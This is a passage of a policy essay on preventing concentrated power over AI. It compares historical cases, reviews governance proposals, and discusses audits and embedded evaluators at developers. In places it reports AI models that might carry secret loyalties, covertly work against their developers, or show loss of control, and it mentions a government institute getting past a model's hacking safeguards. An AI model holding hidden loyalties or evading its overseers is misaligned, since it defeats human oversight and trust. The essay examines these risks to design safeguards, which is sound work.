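Crane thinks Hitler would have struggled to make the same bargain in an economy of smaller firms, because each firm would have had less to give him and he could not have promised monopoly profits to all of them.

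This is plausible, but the 1933 decree also counts against it, because a regime that could create cartels by force did not need to find them already in place. Concentration probably made the takeover faster, but it is much less certain that it made it possible. Others had cited a history of IG Farben as evidence that concentration brings such regimes to power. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by the Niskanen Center, objects that the book is about how the company profited from Nazi war aims, which doesn't show this. Crane notes in *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020) that modern competition law would prohibit most of the conduct that made the German economy so concentrated, which limits what follows for policy.

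Historians also disagree about how free companies were once the Nazi regime was secure. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms kept ample freedom to decide what to produce and where to invest. The state generally respected freedom of contract, even in war-related projects, and offered companies a choice of contracts when it could have used force.

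Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls this a half-truth. He agrees that the regime preferred to offer incentives, but says it had made examples of companies that resisted. It forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933. In 1937, it virtually confiscated iron ore fields from the steel companies. Hermann Göring overcame their opposition by threatening to prosecute executives for economic sabotage. Officials then kept reminding other companies that this could happen again.

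Hayes also looks at projects that companies wanted and the state did not. A company could keep its property and profits, but the state could still prevent it from building a factory. In early 1939, the chemical company Degussa asked for permits and building materials for two factories in its most important lines of business. The official responsible refused for three years, and Degussa lost its leading position in both products.

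According to Hayes, executives' greatest fear was usually losing business to a more cooperative competitor, rather than nationalization. When IG Farben was slow to expand its production of synthetic fibres, the regime set up five new companies to compete with it. In 1940, Farben's managers argued for joining a plan to produce aluminium in occupied Norway because a state-owned company would probably take their place if they declined. Banks that feared being bypassed became more eager to finance the forced sale of Jewish businesses.

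Whichever side of this dispute is right, having many private owners did little to restrain the government. Buchheim and Scherner argue that companies could refuse the regime but mostly chose profitable contracts instead. Hayes argues that they had less freedom to refuse, and that competition among them made refusal more expensive. IG Farben agreed to build a synthetic rubber factory at Auschwitz, where thousands of concentration camp prisoners died working for the company. Hayes sees no reason to think IG Farben would have accepted that site if it had not feared for its monopoly.

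### What a handful of cases can show

Anyone who chooses historical examples already knows how they ended. The Clipper chip is famous because it failed. In October 1994, during the fight over the chip, Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to build their networks so that police could tap them. The companies complied, and the law is still in force. A writer who chose that law as an example instead of the Clipper chip would conclude that governments easily get access to private communications no matter how many companies there are. The two outcomes are compatible because the law bound every telephone company while the chip was voluntary, but a reader given only one example would not learn of this difference.

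The choice of examples can also make monopolies look worse than they are. Cases become well known when something dramatic happens, so a list of famous monopolies will overrepresent scandals. Most countries have a single air traffic control authority, but nobody cites these authorities in debates about concentrated power, because they have not abused their position.

Even a fair selection of cases would be too small to show whether the number of developers matters. Suppose it made no difference, and every case had a 50% chance of ending in serious abuse. If we compared four cases with one developer to four with several, the two groups would differ by two or more abuses 29% of the time by chance.

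The cases are not independent either. AT&T held a monopoly, managed a nuclear weapons laboratory for the government, and agreed to sell the Clipper telephone. Los Alamos and Livermore belonged to the atomic programme that is also the best-known example of a single state project. Several of the American cases therefore reflect the same courts, Congress and Cold War.

Historical cases are more useful for finding mechanisms than for estimating probabilities. One well-documented case is enough to show that competitors can make each other more obedient to a government, but not how often this happens.

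### Where the nuclear comparison fails

People compare AI with nuclear weapons more often than with anything else. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy.

She does find one similarity useful, which is the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. A president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when launched, a released model does damage later, through the many people who use it. Requiring a second person's approval could make a release safer, but it would not control what users do afterwards.

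The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project", the Arabic version of a *Financial Times* column), argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project mainly in who pays for it and who owns it. The Manhattan Project was a model of state industrial policy. AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, after research spending had moved from governments to companies, and it now depends on Wall Street. In Tooze's account, the people making the decisions are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest.

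Tooze's contrast between the origins of AI and nuclear weapons weakens any plan that copies the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the US government built a new organization, and there was no existing atomic industry to take over. A national AI project would have to start with companies that already have shareholders, foreign customers and staff who can resign. But AI's origins need not determine who controls it in ten years. Commercial interests also had a part in the nuclear race. Tooze notes that much of the $5.5 trillion the United States spent on it between 1940 and 1996 went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed.

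AI also differs from the other historical cases, most obviously because people can copy it. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track, whereas a stolen AI model is a file. In this respect AI is closer to cryptography, where one free program, PGP, spread around the world before the government could react. But PGP ran on an ordinary computer, while training a frontier model and running it for millions of users takes data centres full of scarce chips. Controls on chips may therefore work for a while where controls on files would not. Copying can also help a would-be ruler, who would need to corrupt only one model to get any number of loyal assistants.

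AI also serves many purposes. The Atomic Energy Commission could own all the nuclear material in the country without running hospitals, newspapers or banks, but a body with the same authority over AI would affect all of them. Wide use also gives more people a reason to object to a monopoly, since hospitals and banks may depend on AI, while Los Alamos had hardly any customers outside the government.

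The most worrying difference is that AI may replace the people whose cooperation rulers have needed. The Nazi regime needed the managers of German industry. Crane cites a US War Department study which found that the Nazis never built an economic administration and were "helpless" without the companies' organization. They put an official, Paul Walter, in charge of coal, but this went so badly that he lost the post after two years. This dependence gave German executives leverage, though they seldom used it. A government with AI systems that could run a coal industry would not need the executives or the official.

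Finally, AI **may advance faster than institutions respond**. The US government abandoned the Clipper chip about three years after announcing it, which was quick compared with the decades that Parliament spent on the East India Company. Three years is almost as long as the time between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. If AI speeds up AI research, a correction that takes three years could arrive after several more generations of models.

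### Which lessons still apply

Historical lessons apply best to AI when they depend only on who gives orders to whom, and less well when they depend on slow technology or on rulers who need human help.

Rivals that answer to the same authority can check each other's technical work but not the authority's decisions. This was true of Los Alamos and Livermore, which the same government funded and directed, and it would be true of two state-run AI laboratories under one president. AI probably makes the problem worse. Scientists at a weapons laboratory could resign or talk to a journalist, but a laboratory that relied mostly on AI systems would employ fewer people who could do either.

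The German case also applies fairly well to AI. Private owners who can't go to an independent court have little protection against a government, and competition among them can make them easier to control. An AI company might be stronger than IG Farben was if its systems gave it military or intelligence capabilities that the state lacked. But a company able to defy a government by force would itself be a dangerous concentration of power.

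The difference between needing one supplier and needing all of them applies beyond telephones and should help in judging particular threats from AI. For each possible abuse, one can ask how many developers would have to take part.

As with the Human Genome Project, a public developer can end a private company's exclusive access, but only if it stays close to the frontier and shares what it makes. A public AI developer could not always publish everything as that project did, because some AI capabilities could do harm if everyone had access to them, whereas a public genome is mostly harmless.

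The least safe pattern to rely on is the one in which a democracy eventually notices an abuse and corrects it. In the American cases, officials, judges and researchers had years to act, and the organizations they were dealing with still needed human staff during that time.

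## Arrangements between a single project and an open market

In most of the historical cases, checks on concentrated power arrived years after the abuses began. Some people would rather design the checks in advance, by centralizing part of AI development while leaving other organizations able to intervene. To judge these designs, it helps to ask who could stop a misuse, whether that check would survive if the strongest party wanted it gone, and how much speed or safety it would sacrifice.

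### One training project with many sellers

One proposal, from the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note, would split AI development between a single Western project and more than five companies. The project would do all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and would assess each model for catastrophic risks. It could train models further only for its own research and safety work. The companies would then adapt its models and compete to sell products built on them.

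Western developers would no longer race to pre-train bigger models, though a race with China could continue. The project couldn't overcharge the public or steer the technology towards its own products, because it wouldn't have any. It also couldn't use its AI systems or its money for lobbying.

The sellers would know the models well enough to notice and expose some abuses, but they could do little to resist the project, which would control their access to the next model. Any secret loyalty in the shared model would also be present in every seller's product, so buying from five sellers would protect a government from it no better than buying from one. And the project would keep its AI research agents to itself, and this exclusive access could turn a short lead into a decisive one.

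The arrangement works only if the project stays within its limits, and by the proposal's own account, how to ensure this needs more work. AT&T's history is somewhat encouraging, since the 1956 decree kept the company out of other businesses for more than two decades. But enforcing a similar rule against a project with the most advanced AI in the West, and perhaps a president's support, would be much harder than it was for a court to enforce the decree against a telephone company.

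Training has also become harder to separate from selling, because developers now make much of their progress with reinforcement learning after pre-training. The sellers would start racing again if they did this work, but if the project did it, they would receive nearly finished products and have little left to compete over. No such project existed by December 2026. Many companies adapt open-weight models that others trained, but no rule stops the original developers from selling products too.

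### An international project modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar look to Intelsat, the organization that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964. The United States could have built such a system alone, but it wanted partners, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly because it expected AT&T to build a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

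Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, so nothing could pass without its consent. For 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of allies with another 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, that requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

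The allies began with 39.9% of the votes between them. For an important decision, the United States had to win over just under a third of the allied vote, or about a fifth after 60 days. The allies could therefore block such a decision only if most of them voted together. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

These rules could stop a misuse that required a vote, but they would not stop a government from seizing the project's data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive lead. MacAskill's follow-up for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws heavily on Intelsat. He wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI while making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He would give the United States 52% of the votes but distribute control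 over the computers and the trained models. In a crisis, distributed control would probably matter more than the voting rules, because it could give other members a physical means of stopping the project.

Intelsat's weaker members gained influence over time. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the private company the US government had set up to run it. The Americans had accepted early on that they would lose influence, because everyone expected their technological lead to shrink. A country that expected AI research to widen its lead would have less reason to accept such a bargain. America's allies have more leverage today because TSMC and ASML are essential to making advanced chips, but they would lose much of it once the United States had enough chips to complete its AI project.

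Intelsat was set up quickly for an international organization. Congress authorized a global system in August 1962, the founders signed their agreement two years later, and the satellites reached every continent in 1969. The negotiators saved time by starting with a small group and postponing the hardest disputes. Two years would still be a long time if AI were speeding up its own development.

Sharing a project among countries could also make its technology easier to steal. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought preventing the technology from spreading would be hard or even impossible. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest giving full technical access only to a few founding members, such as the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Military uses make the problem harder than it was for satellites,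 because armed forces could build separate satellite systems for their secret communications. MacAskill and Hadshar take no position on whether countries should centralize AGI development, and no government has started such a project.

### A partnership of allied states and companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. It would begin with a pilot project, grow gradually if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects such a partnership to be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one state or by big technology companies.

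The balance of power would change most in the fourth of his five phases, when the partnership absorbs the other projects. Until then, the partnership could add to pluralism as one more developer beside the private ones. Afterwards there would be a single Western project, and protection against concentrated power would depend on its members' ability to restrain one another. Governments could stop before the merger and keep a public developer that competes with the companies.

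Belfield proposes an international inspection agency and chip controls to support the partnership. Countries without approved safety rules could not import the most advanced chips. These controls could work because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that countries control.

The United States would be the hardest member to punish this way. It can cut other countries off from American chip designs, whereas Taiwan and the Netherlands could only slow the supply of new chips to the United States, and the chips already in American data centres would keep working. The cryptographic keys in Bostrom's investment model would take effect much faster, but a dominant member would have to agree to them first.

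Cost was one of Belfield's main reasons for a joint project. He expected training to require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, more than nearly any company could afford. But investors and cloud companies have been willing to finance several private developers on a vast scale, so the case for a partnership now rests more on security and legitimacy. By December 2026 governments had only some of the measures that would support one, such as export controls on chips and public institutes that test models.

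### Safety features for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the US government could centralize AI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Drawing on interviews with experts, she recommends seven features. The most important for limiting concentrated power is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress. The board could forbid the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more permissions.

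The project would also have to show that each stage was safe before starting the next. Both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Staff would report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. The project would also have a unit for diplomacy and crisis planning, research into verifying international agreements, and limits on how much of the project's research AI systems may take over.

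Someone with a safety concern could use a dissent channel that had to resolve the dispute, not just record it. A representative would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. Oppenheimer's loss of his clearance shows why anonymity might matter, although it is hard to protect when only a few people know about a problem.

A president who wanted to misuse the project would face one serious obstacle, a board whose powers came from a law he could not repeal alone. The Atomic Energy Commission was a weaker obstacle, since Truman could order work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of most of its members. But a president might dismiss board members, as Trump did at the FTC, or classify the evidence they would need to win public support. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending warnings about dangerous capabilities to the board, officials in the executive branch and two teams inside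 the project. Sending them to Congress as well would make them harder to suppress.

These features are meant to slow the project down, and leaders who feared losing to China would be tempted to skip them. No such project existed in December 2026. The White House accord calls for companies to have board committees that review safety, but those committees would lack the power Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board.

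### Sharing access and buying from several providers

Other measures would help however many developers there were. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends sharing different capabilities with different groups:

- **Strategy:** the public where possible, and otherwise the developer's staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.
- **Hacking:** first the people who protect critical systems, with several bodies monitoring what they do.
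- **AI research:** the developer's employees and auditors, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty that others have no means of detecting.
- **Weapons:** no wide sharing, but oversight by several parts of government.

Limited sharing can provide much of the protection against concentrated power. If three independent bodies rather than one had a dangerous capability, a would-be ruler would no longer have it to himself, while terrorists would still be far from getting it. Anthropic has done something like this for hacking by giving approved public-sector security teams access to Mythos. But Anthropic chooses who gets access and can withdraw it, and no law requires a developer to share its best research systems.

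Forethought also wants armed forces to buy AI from several providers. This protects against a secret loyalty only if the providers are independent all the way back to the original models. Five arms manufacturers that designed their robots with the same developer's AI could all deliver robots with the same hidden flaw.

Dividing command of autonomous weapons would help against a leader who openly gave illegal orders. Different officers could control separate groups of weapons, or a large group could require several people's approval before acting. The weapons could also have a simple off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgment. These precautions would slow wartime decisions, and using several AI providers could mean accepting some weaker systems.

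The US defence department already deals with several AI developers, but it can change suppliers whenever it likes. Forethought argued in 2025 that contract terms would be hard to remove because a government can't rewrite them on its own. But the department got around Anthropic's terms by switching to another supplier.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards. It still expects them to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. Other powerful people would also have reasons to defend a safeguard that protected them, and a leader would find it harder to justify scrapping one that had few downsides.

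### Audits and embedded evaluators

Forethought wants auditors who look for secret loyalties to see a model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced them, and the history of changes to that code. Developers would divide the work among separate teams and have several people review every change, so that no executive could insert a loyalty alone. They would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places. Checking the fingerprint would reveal later tampering, but not whether the original model already had a secret loyalty.

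All this would slow researchers down. No developer is publicly known to allow complete outside audits of this kind. The closest thing is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, who work inside a company and look for safety problems in general.

Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner that month. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's and says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's independence is doubtful. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant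 business with the companies they assess.

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had studied the Hugging Face attack, offices, company computers and access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic can remove narrowly defined secrets from METR's reports but can't veto the findings, and that METR may publicly dispute the removals.

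OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors.

| Developer | Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can remove some secrets |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | A risk report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
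| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI must confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

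In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks, and none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the plan as a retreat from the promise.

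The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and the company approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw but would be dangerous if the problem were a plot by the company's leaders.

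The assessments could also miss a model's secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive, which is the kind that matters most here. Apollo will look for models that work against their developer's intentions, but a model with this loyalty might be doing exactly what the chief executive intended.

Evaluators also need enough time and staff to use their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Auditors looking for a secret loyalty could not safely delegate that search to the suspect developer's own models.

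Neither company has to keep its evaluators. An executive planning to abuse power could end the arrangement or narrow it at the next renewal. Expelling evaluators suddenly would at least alert the public, which gives METR's continuous presence at Anthropic an advantage over a six-week visit.

### Access for legislatures and courts

Forethought wants developers to tell representatives of every major political party about their most powerful unreleased models, and wants legislative committees and courts to oversee any centralized project. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is a precedent, though not an entirely encouraging one.

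Government testers have much less power than that over private developers. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and took six hours to find a way around its safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly check the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that the company had no obligation to follow the institute's advice.

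The main American testers of AI models, at the Commerce Department and the NSA, work for the president, so they are a poor check on him. Congress has no comparable testing body. A law could give congressional staff a permanent right to examine models and records, including records of the government's own use of AI. A president could not repeal that law alone, though he might obstruct it by denying staff security clearances. The main drawback would be a greater risk of leaks, since the inspections would not need to delay most research.

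Courts usually see internal records only after somebody sues. California's case against OpenAI could reveal some. The state's attorney general claims that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Judges could act sooner if a law required their approval for certain uses of AI, as the law already does for many wiretaps, but someone would still have to tell them when an official had not sought approval.

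### A public stake without control

Kalash proposes letting the public share in AI profits without giving the government control of the companies. Governments would receive small stakes in companies that benefit from public money, computing capacity or contracts. A separate public fund would hold the shares, rather than the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The shares would carry limited voting rights or none, and any public directors would be independent and have a narrow financial duty.

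The government would have no special power over what models output. Companies would still have to compete for contracts and obey safety and competition law, and they could go bankrupt without an automatic rescue. Kalash would also ask for benefits other than money, such as research access to models and cheap computing for universities.

A stake like this would not stop a company from misusing its AI, because the government would have no vote to use against the company's leaders. The advantage is that the government would not gain a new way to misuse AI itself. Regulators and courts would have to guard against misuse by the company, and Kalash worries that a state with shares in a company might investigate it less aggressively.

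That conflict is milder with a small stake than with Senator Sanders's fund. If a public fund held 5% of OpenAI, a safety rule that cut the company's value by 10% would reduce each American's yearly payment by about 60 cents. A later government could still end the separation by restoring the votes or putting the shares under a friendly ministry.

No government had created such a fund for AI developers by December 2026. The U.S. government's stake in Intel is the nearest example among large technology companies. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, also awards chip subsidies and decides where companies may export advanced chips.
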